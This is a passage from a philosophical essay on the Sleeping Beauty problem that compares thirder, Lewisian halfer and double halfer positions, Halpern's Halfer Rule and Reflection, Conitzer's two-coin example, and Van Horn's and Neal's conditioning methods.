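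Elga also mentions a simpler argument, that if the researchers repeated the experiment many times, about a third of the wakings would follow Heads. This is true, but Halpern notes that the coin would also land Heads in half of the *experiments*. The two frequencies are the same for someone with a clock but differ for Beauty, and she can't determine from the frequencies alone which one to adopt as her credence.

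### Lewis's argument for 1/2

Milano's *Bayesian Beauty* gives Lewis's reasoning, which also has three premises. On Sunday, Beauty's credence in Heads should be 1/2, because she knows the coin is fair. She should change it only if she gets new evidence that bears on how the coin landed. Waking up gives her no such evidence, because she knew all along that she would wake at least once. So her credence should still be 1/2.

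Elga agrees about Sunday, and he agrees that Beauty receives no new information, if that means evidence that rules out worlds. But he denies that her credence in Heads can change only when she receives such evidence. When she wakes, her credence in Heads is 1/2 given that it is Monday and 0 given that it is Tuesday, and her overall credence has to be a weighted average of the two.

Lewis accepted that T1 and T2 are equally likely and that Beauty should conditionalize if she learns that it is Monday, so he concluded that her credence in heads should then be 2/3. He therefore disagrees with Elga about what her credence should be when she knows that the coin has not yet been tossed. *The Relevance of Self-Locating Beliefs* (Titelbaum 2008) traces Elga's premise to the Principal Principle, which Lewis had formulated in 1980. The principle requires someone who knows the chance of an outcome to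 adopt that chance as her credence, unless she has evidence about the outcome itself. Lewis had to treat "it is Monday" as such evidence. According to Milano, he acknowledged that the result was puzzling and called it a case of getting evidence about the future.

This is hard to accept. The researchers wake Beauty on Monday however the coin lands, so it is hard to see how learning that it is Monday could tell her anything about a toss that evening. The double halfer avoids the problem by keeping Beauty's credence in heads at 1/2, but has to reject a premise about learning that both Elga and Lewis accept.

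### Being Monday and learning that it is Monday

Halpern disputes that premise. He agrees that if Beauty learns that it is Monday, her credence in Heads should be 1/2, but he denies that this settles what her conditional credence in Heads, given that it is Monday, should be while she doesn't know the day.

The two can differ in ordinary life. In an example from Richmond Thomason, a man thinks his wife is much cleverer than he is. He thinks that if she is unfaithful, he will very probably never learn of it. If he does learn that she is unfaithful, he can hardly go on thinking that he is unlikely to find out, because anyone who learns something also gains the evidence that they have learned it.

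Halpern's model of Beauty includes this fact. On Monday the researchers may or may not tell her what day it is, and on Tuesday they tell her nothing. Suppose there is an even chance that they tell her, whichever way the coin lands. There are then four equally likely worlds:

- If they tell her, two worlds remain, and the coin landed Heads in one of them. The Halfer Rule gives Heads 1/2.
- If they don't tell her, she can rule out only the world where the coin landed Heads and they told her. She can't rule out the one where it landed Tails and they told her, because today may be Tuesday and she may have forgotten. Three worlds remain, each with credence 1/3.

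In the uninformed case, suppose she divides each world's credence evenly among the positions it contains. Monday with Heads then has credence 1/3, and Monday with Tails has 1/6, so her credence in Heads given that it is Monday is 2/3. But if she had *learned* that it was Monday, it would have been 1/2. (Halpern says that her overall credence in Heads on an uninformed waking is 1/2. His own rule makes it 1/3 with these numbers, and it approaches 1/2 only as the chance of an announcement approaches zero. The difference between 2/3 and 1/2 remains either way.)

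The model shows that the premise is not a truism, but it doesn't refute Elga's argument. Titelbaum discusses a version of the story in which the researchers always tell Beauty what day it is before she goes back to sleep, and she knows this in advance. She therefore learns that it is Monday whenever she wakes on Monday, so the announcement can't give her extra information of the kind in Thomason's example. The Halfer Rule still gives Heads 1/2 both when she wakes and after the announcement, which doesn't match her earlier credence of 2/3 given Monday, so the halfer needs some other reason not to conditionalize.

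### Why keep the two kinds of belief apart?

What Titelbaum calls the Relevance-Limiting Thesis is the claim that someone who learns only self-locating information should never change a credence about the world in response. The most natural reason to accept it is that one's position in a world seems to be no evidence about which world it is. Titelbaum rejects the thesis, but he gives an example that makes it plausible. A woman is at home alone in the dark, with the phone unplugged, watching a film she has seen a hundred times. She knows exactly what she will experience for the next hour, and as the film goes on she learns only that time has passed. It seems that her opinions about the world should stay the same.

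In *Sleeping Beauty and the Dynamics of De Se Beliefs*, Meacham turns this intuition into a procedure called compartmentalized conditionalization. It starts from a person's hypothetical priors, fixed credences that encode how she would respond to any evidence. She first rules out the worlds that don't fit her evidence and rescales her priors in the rest. Then she divides each remaining world's credence among the positions in it that still fit. Centred conditionalization, the alternative, rescales the credences in all the remaining positions together in one step.

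Suppose there are two worlds, A and B, each containing two positions, and a person gives each of the four positions credence 1/4. She then learns that she is not in one of the positions in A. If she rescales all her credences together, the three remaining positions get 1/3 each, and her credence in A falls to 1/3. If she compartmentalizes, her credence in A stays at 1/2 and goes entirely to its one remaining position. Meacham compares credence to water in a tank. When part of an undivided tank closes off, the water level rises everywhere else. If inner walls divide the tank into cells, water leaves a cell only when the whole cell closes off.

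Compartmentalizing has the advantage that an agent's credences in worlds can't jump merely because time passes. At 6:01 a person watching a clock drops every position at which it is 6:00 and adopts new ones. If she simply rescales her priors over positions, her credence in A could jump, because her priors for the 6:01 positions may not be in the same proportions as those for the 6:00 positions. Meacham says that she needs a further principle to keep her credences continuous. If she compartmentalizes, her credences in worlds depend only on which worlds remain.

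Meacham worked out most of this before he learned that Halpern and Mark Tuttle had proposed essentially the same view in 1993. The main difference is that Halpern and Tuttle don't say how to divide a world's credence among its positions. Their version is enough for the Halfer Rule, which doesn't use that division.

Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, argues that no division of credence is rationally required. She distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty about one's position. Someone who wakes without an alarm and wonders what time it is has only *superficially* self-locating uncertainty. She wakes once that morning, so each possible time belongs to a different world, and her credences can reflect what she knows about how long people sleep. The uncertainty is *pure* when all the positions belong to the same world, as in another of Elga's examples, where Dr Evil learns that somebody has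 made an exact duplicate of him and can't tell which of the two he is. No physical process determined which of the two he would be, so his credences can't reflect one.

Adlam adapts a case from David Albert to argue that practical success couldn't decide how he should divide his credence. Researchers make five copies of a sleeping woman, destroy the original, and assign the copies the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10. They keep the copies in a coma for a year and feed each one in proportion to her number, so they end up with very different masses. When the copies wake, each has to bet on her own number before she can find out how heavy she is. They should all bet on 1 if they want the largest total winnings, since two of them will be right, but on 10 if they care about each copy's winnings in proportion to her mass. Once they have settled what they care about, they have nothing left to discover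 about which credences serve them best. By contrast, a gambler betting on a die still has to find out whether it is loaded, even after she has settled her goals.

Adlam thinks that in a pure case, a person is free to divide her credence among identical positions however she likes. The obvious objection is that the positions deserve equal credence because nothing favours any of them. Adlam replies that having no *possible* reason to favour one position is different from having reasons that happen to balance, and draws on an example from the history of the principle of indifference. If someone drops a needle on a wooden floor, the chance that it crosses a crack depends on whether one treats all angles as equally likely or all vertical distances between the needle's two ends. To choose correctly, one has to know how people drop the needle, and a pure case has no such process to examine.

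Adlam sets Sleeping Beauty aside because it mixes uncertainty about the world with pure uncertainty about the day, but she remarks in a footnote that her view favours the double halfer. To see why, suppose Beauty is free to give Monday three quarters of her credence in Tails, instead of half. Elga's claim that H1 and T1 are equally likely would then make her credence in Heads 3/7 on waking. Lewis's rule, adjusted in the same way, would make it 4/7 after she learns that it is Monday. In both cases, an arbitrary preference between two days would affect her opinion about the coin, which the Halfer Rule prevents.

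Even if Adlam is right that nothing fixes how Beauty should divide her credence among the positions within a world, it doesn't follow that Beauty should assign credences to worlds first and divide them afterwards. Adlam assumes that order when she extends her argument to several worlds, but a thirder assigns weight to positions directly. The number of positions in a world might still matter even if the division of credence among them were arbitrary.

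### Titelbaum's case that position matters

Titelbaum tries to refute the Relevance-Limiting Thesis without appealing to indifference, frequencies, chances or bets. He starts with a modest replacement for conditionalization. A person should conditionalize between two times only if she is still certain later of everything she was certain of earlier. The rule therefore doesn't apply to the professor waiting for noon, who has to stop being certain that it isn't noon.

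Another principle, Titelbaum's, deals with claims such as "it is now afternoon", whose truth changes over time. Olga wakes to find her clock blinking 6 a.m., so it has reset during the night, but she is certain that it is no more than a few hours wrong. She goes back to sleep and wakes again when it reads 2 p.m. She is now certain that "it is now afternoon" has the same truth-value as "it is afternoon the second time Olga wakes". The second claim's truth-value doesn't change over time, so she can conditionalize on what the clock reads at her second waking to find how confident to be in that claim, and then be equally confident that it is now afternoon. The principle allows this whenever a person has, at each time, a fixed description that she is certain picks out the present moment.

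Beauty has no such description when she wakes, because she can't replace "today" with "Monday" or "Tuesday". But Titelbaum can still compare her credences on Monday morning and Monday evening, supposing that the researchers tell her the day in between. She loses no relevant certainty over that period, so she should conditionalize on "it is Monday". Since Heads implies that it is Monday, this gives:

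evening credence in Heads = morning credence in Heads ÷ morning credence that it is Monday

In the morning, her credence that it is Monday is less than 1, so dividing by it must raise her credence in Heads. That credence rises from 1/3 to 1/2 for the thirder and from 1/2 to 2/3 for the Lewisian halfer. It cannot stay at 1/2, where the double halfer says it should stay.

By Monday evening Beauty can again translate "today" into "Monday", just as she could translate it into "Sunday" the day before. If her Sunday credence of 1/2 in Heads therefore carries over to Monday evening, her credence on Monday morning must have been lower. Titelbaum concludes that she should lower her credence in Heads when she wakes, although she has learned only self-locating information. That would make the Relevance-Limiting Thesis false.

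Adlam thinks the disagreement comes from confusing the two kinds of uncertainty. Someone who wakes and sees that it is seven o'clock learns how long a certain human being slept, and may revise her opinion of that person's health. Her beliefs about the world change, but her evidence is only superficially self-locating. Adlam holds that the thesis is true of pure cases, where the evidence picks out a position in each world and gives no independent information about which world is actual. This accounts for the simplest counterexamples, but it doesn't answer Titelbaum's argument about Monday evening. To resist that argument, a double halfer has to say that Beauty shouldn't conditionalize even though she has been awake all day, has forgotten nothing since the morning and has learned something she already considered possible. That is hard to accept, because conditionalization was designed for circumstances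 like these. Still, Titelbaum says the best support for his framework is that it gives the right answers in stories where everyone agrees on them, and people disagree about the answer in Beauty's.

### Which rules keep Reflection?

Halpern proves a result that supports the Halfer Rule. If an agent has perfect recall and follows the rule, the agent's credences about the world always change by conditionalization, whether or not the agent has a clock. Halpern's Theorem 4.3 and Corollary 4.4 then establish the general version of Reflection for these credences.

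The proof adapts the calculation for someone with a clock. For each state of information that the agent might be in at a given future time, we collect the worlds that contain a position fitting that state. Without a clock, these sets of worlds may overlap, as they did for Collins's prisoner. But Halpern shows that if the agent has perfect recall, either two sets share no worlds or one contains the other. We can therefore discard every set that lies inside another. The remaining sets form a partition, and the agent's initial credence is a weighted average of his credences given each of them. States whose sets are discarded get weight 0, which is why the weights needn't match the probability that he will be in each state.

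If the model leaves out her sleep, Beauty has perfect recall and only one possible state on waking, which is compatible with both heads and tails. In that state, the Halfer Rule gives her a credence of 1/2 in heads, the same as on Sunday. The thirder rule gives 1/3, so it violates even the general version of the Reflection Principle.

Elga accepts this consequence. He thinks Beauty is a counterexample even to a version of Reflection that applies only to someone who is certain she will receive no new information and suffer no cognitive mishap before tomorrow.

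Other thirders dispute that Beauty violates the principle. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer doubts that one may single out Monday for the comparison. Milano argues precisely for a similar doubt, drawing on Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane. A person needn't defer to her credence at a later time if she won't know that the time has come and learning that it had come would change her credence. Both conditions hold on Monday morning, because Beauty won't know that it is Monday, and finding out would move her credence in Heads from 1/3 back to 1/2.

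Milano also argues that the thirder's Beauty conditionalizes after all. The usual model leaves out the combination of Heads and Tuesday, because Beauty is asleep then. Milano puts it back. Let *a* be her prior credence that today is Monday given Heads, and *b* the same given Tails, supposing in each case that today is one of the two days of the experiment. Being awake rules out Heads and Tuesday, so if she conditionalizes:

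credence in Heads on waking = a ÷ (1 + a)

credence in Heads after learning that it is Monday = a ÷ (a + b)

If *a* and *b* are both 1/2, the results are 1/3 and 1/2, the thirder's answers. If *a* is 1 and *b* is 1/2, the results are 1/2 and 2/3, Lewis's answers. The double halfer's answers require *a* and *b* to both be 1. Milano considers this a drawback, because Beauty would then be certain that it is Monday even if the coin landed Tails.

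Milano prefers 1/2 for both, since the experiment lasts two days however the coin lands. On that assumption, Beauty's prior credence that she is awake "today" is only 3/4, so waking up is evidence. Beauty could never observe herself asleep on Tuesday, but Milano replies that we assign credence to other things we could never observe, such as our own death in a plane crash when we buy travel insurance. Milano also points out that Lewis's values require Beauty to be certain that she is awake given that it is Tuesday, although the researchers wake her on Tuesday only if the coin lands Tails.

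A visitor who checks on Beauty on a randomly chosen day of the experiment reasons exactly as Milano describes. If he finds her awake, his credence in Heads should fall to 1/3. If he finds her asleep, it should rise to 1. He will find her awake with probability 3/4, so his expected credence is 3/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 1 = 1/2, and he can't predict which way he will change his mind. Beauty can predict her own change, because she can never observe herself asleep. Milano's model shows how she could reach 1/3 by conditionalizing, but the model alone doesn't make her expected future credence equal her current one, as Reflection normally requires. Milano excuses this mismatch because Beauty won't know it is Monday. That excuse is weaker for her than for Collins's prisoner, because her credence will be 1/3 at every waking.

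The same excuse, that Beauty doesn't know what day it is, works better for the thirder than for the Lewisian halfer. Suppose the researchers promise to tell her on Monday evening that it is Monday. If they keep the promise, she will know that the time she anticipated has come. The thirder's credence in heads will then return to 1/2, while the Lewisian's will rise to 2/3, a foreseeable change that the Lewisian can't attribute to not knowing the day.

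The Halfer Rule passes that test too, but Halpern's theorem covers it only if the agent has perfect recall. Beauty lacks perfect recall in his model in which the researchers might tell her the day, because by Tuesday she has forgotten anything they told her. If there is an even chance that they tell her on Monday, the Halfer Rule gives Heads 1/2 if they do and 1/3 if they don't. On Sunday, her expected credence for Monday is therefore 5/12, less than the 1/2 she starts with. A halfer can offer the thirder's excuse, since Beauty won't know that it is Monday unless they tell her. Her Sunday credence is at least within the range of what she might believe. In the two-coin experiment, her Sunday credence falls outside that range, because the Halfer Rule moves it the same way whatever she sees.

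## The two-coin experiment: a forecast that shifts whatever the agent sees

In Elga's story, a coin decides how often Beauty wakes, and the Halfer Rule keeps her credence in Heads at 1/2. Conitzer (2015), in *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule*, describes a case in which she always wakes twice and the rule changes her credence anyway. On Sunday, the researchers toss two fair coins without showing her the results, and put her to sleep. On Monday, they wake her, show her the first coin, and make her forget the waking. On Tuesday, they wake her and show her the second coin. She can't tell the coins apart, so what she sees doesn't reveal the day.

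There are four equally likely worlds. HT, for example, is the world where the first coin landed heads and the second landed tails:

| | HH | HT | TH | TT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credence on Sunday | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| What she sees on Monday | Heads | Heads | Tails | Tails |
| What she sees on Tuesday | Heads | Tails | Heads | Tails |

On Sunday, Beauty's credence that the coins match, with both heads or both tails, should be 1/2. Suppose she then wakes and sees heads. Whichever coin she is looking at, the other one is fair, so the chance that it also landed heads is 1/2. Conitzer thinks it obvious that her credence should still be 1/2.

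Under the Halfer Rule, the agent's credence that the coins match falls to 1/3 whichever face she sees. If she sees heads, she rules out only TT. The other three worlds get credence 1/3 each, and the coins match in only one of them, HH. If she sees tails, she rules out only HH, and the coins match in only one of the remaining three worlds, TT.

Conitzer next has the researchers tell her the day, a little while after she has seen the coin. If she saw heads, learning that it is Monday rules out TH and leaves HH and HT, while learning that it is Tuesday rules out HT and leaves HH and TH. Her credence in a match is 1/2 in either case, and the same is true if she saw tails. So her credence moves from 1/2 to 1/3 and back to 1/2, whatever she sees and whichever day it is.

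The thirder rule keeps her credence in a match at 1/2. When she sees heads, HH contains two positions that fit her evidence, while HT and TH contain one each. The weights are therefore 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and her credence in a match is 1/2. Once she knows the day, one position fits her evidence in each of two worlds, so her credence is still 1/2. By coincidence, the Halfer Rule is the one that gives 1/3 here. Lewis's rule also gives 1/2 throughout if she is awake for a moment before she looks at the coin, because each world then starts with two positions.

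### A fall on waking and a rise on learning the day

Beauty's credence on waking violates even the general version of Reflection, since it can only be 1/3 and her Sunday credence is 1/2. The thirder's Beauty also violates it in Elga's story. Conitzer thinks the Halfer Rule's violation is more serious, but he leaves it to later work to say exactly in what sense. In Elga's story, Beauty sleeps through Tuesday if the coin lands Heads. If she could notice in her sleep that nobody had woken her, her credence in Heads would be 1. Critics of the thirder therefore have to compare Sunday with Monday alone, which she can't distinguish from Tuesday when she wakes. In the two-coin experiment, critics of the Halfer Rule can compare Sunday with either day, because Beauty is awake on both and her credence is 1/3 on both.

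A halfer could still use the excuse that Milano offers the thirder, since Beauty won't know that it is Monday, and finding out would change her credence from 1/3 to 1/2. The excuse is as good for the halfer as it is for the thirder.

It can't excuse the rise from 1/3 back to 1/2. Beauty is awake the whole time. She knows that the researchers are about to tell her the day, that she will know when they have done so, and that her credence will then be 1/2. Conitzer calls this perhaps the most egregious violation of all and contrasts it with the journey to Shangri La, where the traveller on the mountain path ignores his later credence because he is about to lose information. Beauty's later credence will be better informed than her current one, because she is about to gain information and will lose none.

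Elga's story contains a milder form of this problem. Suppose the researchers tell Beauty the day at every waking. Under the Halfer Rule, her credence in Heads stays at 1/2 if it is Monday and drops to 0 if it is Tuesday, so unless she was already certain that it was Monday, her expected credence after the announcement is below the 1/2 she has before it. A thirder's expected credence equals her current credence of 1/3, because she has credence 2/3 that it is Monday, and 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 0 = 1/3.

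The same shift occurs with more than two coins, though Conitzer doesn't work out those cases. Suppose there are three coins on three days. All three land alike in two of the eight worlds, so Beauty's credence that they did is 1/4 on Sunday. When she sees heads, she can rule out only the world with three tails. The coins are alike in one of the remaining seven worlds, so her credence under the Halfer Rule is 1/7. Learning the day leaves four worlds and returns her credence to 1/4. Under the thirder rule it stays at 1/4 throughout, because three of the twelve positions where she sees heads are in the world with three heads. With ten coins, the Halfer Rule almost halves her credence each time she looks at a coin, from 1/512 to 1/1,023, and learning the day restores it to 1/512.

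The predictable fall in her credence also occurs with biased coins, although Conitzer's claim that the coin she sees tells her nothing about a match holds only for fair ones. If each coin has a 2/3 chance of landing heads, her credence in a match on Sunday is 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3, or 5/9. Seeing heads should now raise it to 2/3 and seeing tails should lower it to 1/3, which are the values the thirder rule gives. The Halfer Rule gives 1/2 after heads and 1/5 after tails, so her credence falls either way. When she then learns the day, it rises to 2/3 if she saw heads and to 1/3 if she saw tails.

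### Evidence that overlaps

The Halfer Rule has Beauty conditionalize correctly at each step on the set of worlds that her evidence leaves open. The trouble is that these sets are not a partition. She sees heads at some time in HH, HT and TH, and she sees tails at some time in HT, TH and TT. Each set has probability 3/4, so together they add up to 3/2, because HT and TH belong to both. If we weight her credence after each sight by the probability of the corresponding set, we get:

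3/4 × 1/3 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/2

The total equals her Sunday credence, as it should, but the weights add up to more than 1, so the total isn't an average of 1/3 and 1/3, which would have to be 1/3.

The overlap also explains the direction of each change. The worlds where the coins differ remain possible whichever face she sees, but each world where they match is compatible with only one face. Looking at a coin therefore favours the worlds where they differ. Learning the day has the opposite effect. Once she has seen heads, HH remains possible whichever day the researchers tell her it is, while HT is compatible only with Monday and TH only with Tuesday. The two distortions cancel, so her credence returns to 1/2.

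Beauty's expected credence in a match would stay at 1/2 if she instead asked the researchers whether at least one coin landed heads. They would say yes with probability 3/4, and her credence in a match should then be 1/3. They would say no with probability 1/4, and she would then be certain of a match, since both coins must have landed tails. Her expected credence is therefore 3/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 1 = 1/2. The Halfer Rule treats seeing heads like a yes to this question and seeing tails like a yes to the corresponding question about tails, so nothing she sees can raise her credence in a match. In TT, an honest answer about heads would have made her certain of a match, but under the rule she sees tails and her credence drops to 1/3.

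### Why Halpern's theorem doesn't help

Halpern proved that anyone with perfect recall who follows the Halfer Rule satisfies the general version of Reflection. Conitzer's example doesn't contradict the theorem, because Beauty lacks perfect recall. Suppose she wakes and sees tails. If it is Monday in TT, this is the only waking state she has been in. If it is Tuesday in HT, she has already been in another, in which she saw heads. With perfect recall she could tell the two situations apart, because her history is different in each, but she can't. Leaving her sleep out of the model gave her perfect recall in Elga's story, but it can't do so here, because she may see different things at the two wakings.

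The proof of the theorem fails at the step where Halpern shows that any two sets of worlds compatible with an agent's possible evidence are either disjoint or nested. The sets for heads and tails are neither, because they share HT and TH and each contains a world the other lacks. Collins's prisoner also had overlapping evidence sets, but one lay inside the other, which was enough to keep his original credence within the permitted range.

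The problem disappears if Beauty keeps her memory. Suppose the researchers don't use the drug, but she doesn't notice that a day has passed if she sees the same face again. When she first sees heads, she can now rule out TH as well as TT, because in TH she would remember seeing tails. That leaves HH and HT, so on Monday her credence in a match is 1/2 whichever face she sees. On Tuesday it is 0 if she has seen both faces and 1/2 otherwise. Her Sunday credence of 1/2 is therefore at the top of the range of her later credences, rather than outside it.

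The rise from 1/3 to 1/2 comes from her lack of perfect recall, even though she forgets nothing between seeing the coin and learning the day and, if it is Monday, has not yet forgotten anything. Perfect recall must hold in every situation she can't rule out, including those she isn't in. When she sees heads on Monday, she can't rule out that it is Tuesday in TH and that she has forgotten seeing tails. The traveller to Shangri La lacks perfect recall in the same way.

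The theorem therefore supports the Halfer Rule less than it seemed to. Halpern concludes that only this approach supports Reflection "in general", but the theorem requires perfect recall, so it does not guarantee Reflection for agents who forget. Halpern begins the same paper by observing that people and computers have limited resources and routinely forget things.

### Can a halfer defend 1/3?

Beauty has learned something. On Sunday TT was possible, and now that she has seen heads she knows it isn't. People often change their minds when they get new evidence, and that isn't irrational even if no one has tampered with their memory. This is the simplest defence of her lower credence, but it fails because evidence that is certain to lower her credence whatever it turns out to be can't be a good reason for lowering it. Halpern remarks that it is risky to conditionalize on a fact without considering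 how one came to learn it, and mentions the Monty Hall problem, in which a game-show host opens a door that he knows has no prize behind it. Beauty learns that at least one coin landed heads by looking at a coin that could have shown her tails.

Frequencies seem to offer the halfer better support. If the researchers run the experiment 400 times, she will see heads at least once in about 300 runs, and the coins will match in about 100 of those, so 1/3 is a real frequency. But she will also see tails at least once in about 300 runs, and the coins will match in about 100 of those. The two groups add up to about 600 runs, not 400, because the roughly 200 runs with different faces are in both. If we count wakings instead, she sees heads about 400 times, and about half of these are in runs where the coins match.

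A more elaborate defence has Beauty decide on Sunday which face to look out for, say heads. If she then sees heads, the event she was waiting for has happened in this run, and her credence in a match falls to 1/3. If she sees tails, or hasn't chosen a face, she learns only that the coin landed one way or the other, and her credence stays at 1/2. This avoids the strange result that her credence falls whatever she sees, but it can still fall and can never rise. In the question-and-answer version, a "no" makes her certain of a match. Here she could be certain only if she knew that she hadn't seen heads on either day, and the drug prevents her from knowing that. It is also hard to believe that two people who see the same coin under the same conditions should disagree about the other coin merely because one of them had been looking out for heads.

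The answer of 1/3 has no appeal if we replace the two days with two people. Suppose Ann and Ben sit in separate rooms, and the researchers show each of them one of the coins. Ann sees heads. She knows that she herself has seen heads, which is more specific than knowing that somebody has, so her credence that Ben's coin matches hers should be 1/2. A halfer can reply that Ann knows which person she is, while Beauty doesn't know which day it is. The cases do differ in this way, but not knowing the day is no evidence that the coins landed differently.

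Conitzer admits that 1/3 is more plausible in a variant where Beauty sleeps through the days when the coin landed tails. He regards 1/3 as untenable in the original experiment, and none of these defences gives a reason to disagree.

### A Beauty who reads random bits

The same shift can happen in Elga's own story if Beauty notices anything at all after she wakes. In the forum post *Sleeping Beauty Resolved?*, Van Horn (2018) imagines Beauty as an AI whose only experience on waking is a sequence of random bits. Each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The bits are independent of the coin, and Tuesday's bits are independent of Monday's.

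Van Horn's AI conditionalizes only on the fact that Beauty sees this sequence at some time in the experiment. Suppose she has read one bit, and it was 0. There are now six worlds, because a world has to specify the bits as well as the coin:

| World | Credence on Sunday | Does she read 0 at some waking? |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, then 0 on Monday | 1/4 | Yes |
| Heads, then 1 on Monday | 1/4 | No |
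| Tails, then 0 on Monday and 0 on Tuesday | 1/8 | Yes |
| Tails, then 0 on Monday and 1 on Tuesday | 1/8 | Yes |
| Tails, then 1 on Monday and 0 on Tuesday | 1/8 | Yes |
| Tails, then 1 on Monday and 1 on Tuesday | 1/8 | No |

The remaining worlds have a total credence of 5/8, and Heads has 1/4, so her credence in Heads is now (1/4)/(5/8) = 2/5. The same calculation would have given 2/5 if the bit had been 1.

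In general, let p be the chance that a given waking begins with exactly the bits she has read. After n bits, p is 2^−n. If the coin landed Heads, she has one chance to read this sequence, so the probability that she reads it at some time is p. If it landed Tails, she has two chances, and the probability is 2p − p², where the subtraction avoids counting twice the case in which both wakings begin with the same bits. Since Heads and Tails started out equally likely:

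credence in Heads = p ÷ (p + 2p − p²) = 1 ÷ (3 − p)

Before she reads anything, p is 1 and her credence is 1/2. It falls to 2/5 after one bit, 4/11 after two and 8/23 after three, and continues towards 1/3. She can foresee every step, because her credence depends on how many bits she has read and not on what the bits are.

A commenter on the post asked why Beauty doesn't lower her credence before reading the next bit, if she knows that she will lower it whether the bit is 0 or 1. Van Horn replied in the comments and in a follow-up, *Sleeping Beauty Resolved (?) Pt. 2*, that the usual argument for lowering it in advance assumes that only one of the possible pieces of evidence can be true. If the coin landed Tails, she may read 0 on one day and 1 on the other. The probability that she reads 0 at some time is 5/8, and the same holds for 1. Because these probabilities add up to 5/4, a credence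 of 2/5 after reading either bit is consistent with a credence of 1/2 beforehand: 5/8 × 2/5 + 5/8 × 2/5 = 1/2.

The diagnosis is the same as in the two-coin experiment, with the mixed Tails worlds in place of HT and TH. It shows that her credences obey the laws of probability, but not that they are reasonable. Suppose the first bit arrives in a sealed file. If she leaves it closed, her credence in Heads is 1/2. If she opens it, her credence will be 2/5 whatever the file contains. She knows this in advance, so she doesn't need to read the file. By Savage's Sure-Thing Principle, her credence should already be 2/5, and the same argument applies to every later file. The only credence consistent with this reasoning is the limit, 1/3, which the thirder rule gives her however many bits she reads.

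Van Horn conditionalizes only on the fact that Beauty reads the sequence *at some time* because, he argues, classical logic, on which probability theory rests, has no place for words such as "today". A proposition has to keep the same truth-value throughout the problem, and "today is Monday" doesn't. Another commenter objected that if the researchers give Beauty a cookie on Monday and ice cream on Tuesday, she can surely have beliefs about "in five minutes I will get a cookie". This is Perry's point about the professor and the noon meeting. Van Horn's rule keeps the mathematics simple, but it leaves out beliefs that people act on.

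One commenter compared Beauty's evidence to learning about a man's two children. If we learn that at least one of them was born on a Tuesday, the probability that both were is 1/13. If we pick a child at random and learn that this child was born on a Tuesday, the probability is 1/7, the same as the chance that the other child was. The commenter argued that Beauty's evidence is of the second sort, since she reads the bits of the waking she is in. Van Horn replied that this would be right if the researchers woke her on just one day and chose it unpredictably, but after Tails they wake her on both. The reply is fair in that nobody picks a waking for her, but this doesn't make the bit she reads any more informative about the coin.

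### Conditioning on everything one remembers

Van Horn's method generalises one that the statistician Radford Neal had proposed for a wider family of puzzles about what people can infer from their own existence. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, starts from the principle that one should conditionalize on all one's evidence. We can usually ignore most of it, such as the name of a kindergarten teacher when predicting tomorrow's weather. But including an irrelevant fact does no harm, and in puzzling cases we can't always tell which facts are irrelevant. So Neal would have people conditionalize on all their memories, while ignoring the "indexical" information that those memories are *theirs*. They would conditionalize on the fact that somebody with exactly these memories exists.

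For a human Beauty this is a great deal of evidence. A fly may crawl up the wall on Monday and down it on Tuesday, and her heart rate and blood sugar will never be quite the same twice. The chance that a given waking matches her present experience in every detail is tiny, so p in Van Horn's formula is almost 0. Two wakings are almost exactly twice as likely as one to produce a match, so her credence in Heads is very close to 1/3. Neal reaches the thirder's answer without assigning any credence to "today is Monday".

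Neal uses an experiment without amnesia to show why the details matter. You are one of the subjects, and you think the total number of subjects is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 20. Each subject flips a fair coin three times in a separate room, and you get heads, tails, tails. If you conditionalize only on the fact that *some* subject got this sequence, the probability that you are the only subject falls from 0.05 to 0.0093, and the probability that there are twenty rises to 0.0690. Neal calls this reasoning invalid. You were bound to get some sequence, so it shouldn't matter which one, while the fact that you were recruited should favour a large number of subjects more strongly. If you also include your age, hair colour, and tastes in music and food, the probability that some subject fits the full description is almost exactly proportional to the number of subjects. The two probabilities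 then become 0.0048 and 0.0952, the same as if you conditionalize on the fact that *you* were recruited and got heads, tails, tails.

By this standard, an AI's credence of 2/5 after reading one bit looks like a mistake. Yet Neal's method can't correct it, because that bit is all the evidence the AI has about this waking. Neal assumes that the chance of repeating an experience exactly is extremely small, and for two of his puzzles about cosmology he recommends setting aside universes so large that they would probably contain several observers with identical memories. The method gives sensible answers within those limits, but outside them it gives the kind of answer that Neal rejects in the coin-flipping experiment.

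Van Horn shows how sensitive the method is to the similarity between the two wakings. If the researchers put a white marble by the bed on one day and a black one on the other, the experiences can't match, and Beauty's credence in Heads is exactly 1/3. If she is an AI and they replay Monday's inputs on Tuesday, it is exactly 1/2. By choosing how likely her experiences are to be identical, they can give her any credence in between. A commenter on the follow-up objected that the method treats identical experiences too differently from nearly identical ones. Suppose she will see a dot in the exact centre of her vision on Monday, and a dot slightly to the right of it if she wakes on Tuesday. A difference too small for her to notice shouldn't affect her opinion about the coin, but there is no natural point at which two experiences stop being the same.

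Neal has independent arguments for 1/3. In one, a Prince sleeps in Beauty's room. The researchers wake him on both days however the coin lands, and he loses his memory as she does. When he wakes and finds Beauty awake, his credence in Heads should be 1/3, because her being awake is twice as likely after Tails. The two can talk and have the same information, so Neal sees no reason for Beauty to disagree with the Prince. Neal asks whether it would matter if the Prince were behind a curtain, or weren't there at all.

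Another case involves no amnesia. A sailor visits two ports, and in each there is a woman who wants to have his child. He tosses a fair coin and has one child if it lands heads and two, one with each woman, if it lands tails. If it lands heads, the mother will be the woman whose city comes first in a guidebook he hasn't read. You are his child, and you don't know whether he has another or which city the book lists first. Your mother was certain to have a child if the coin landed tails but had only an even chance if it landed heads, so your credence in heads should be 1/3. If you then learn from the guidebook that your city comes first, your credence should rise to 1/2, just as thirders say Beauty's should when she learns that it is Monday.

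These cases make 1/3 look like a sensible credence for someone in Beauty's position, but they don't explain how she can foresee adopting it. The sailor's child had no earlier credence to abandon. The child's mother did, and her possible later credences average out to it, because she would have become certain of heads if the sailor had not chosen her. Neal accepts that the Sleeping Beauty problem, seen this way, is not really about updating beliefs on new information.

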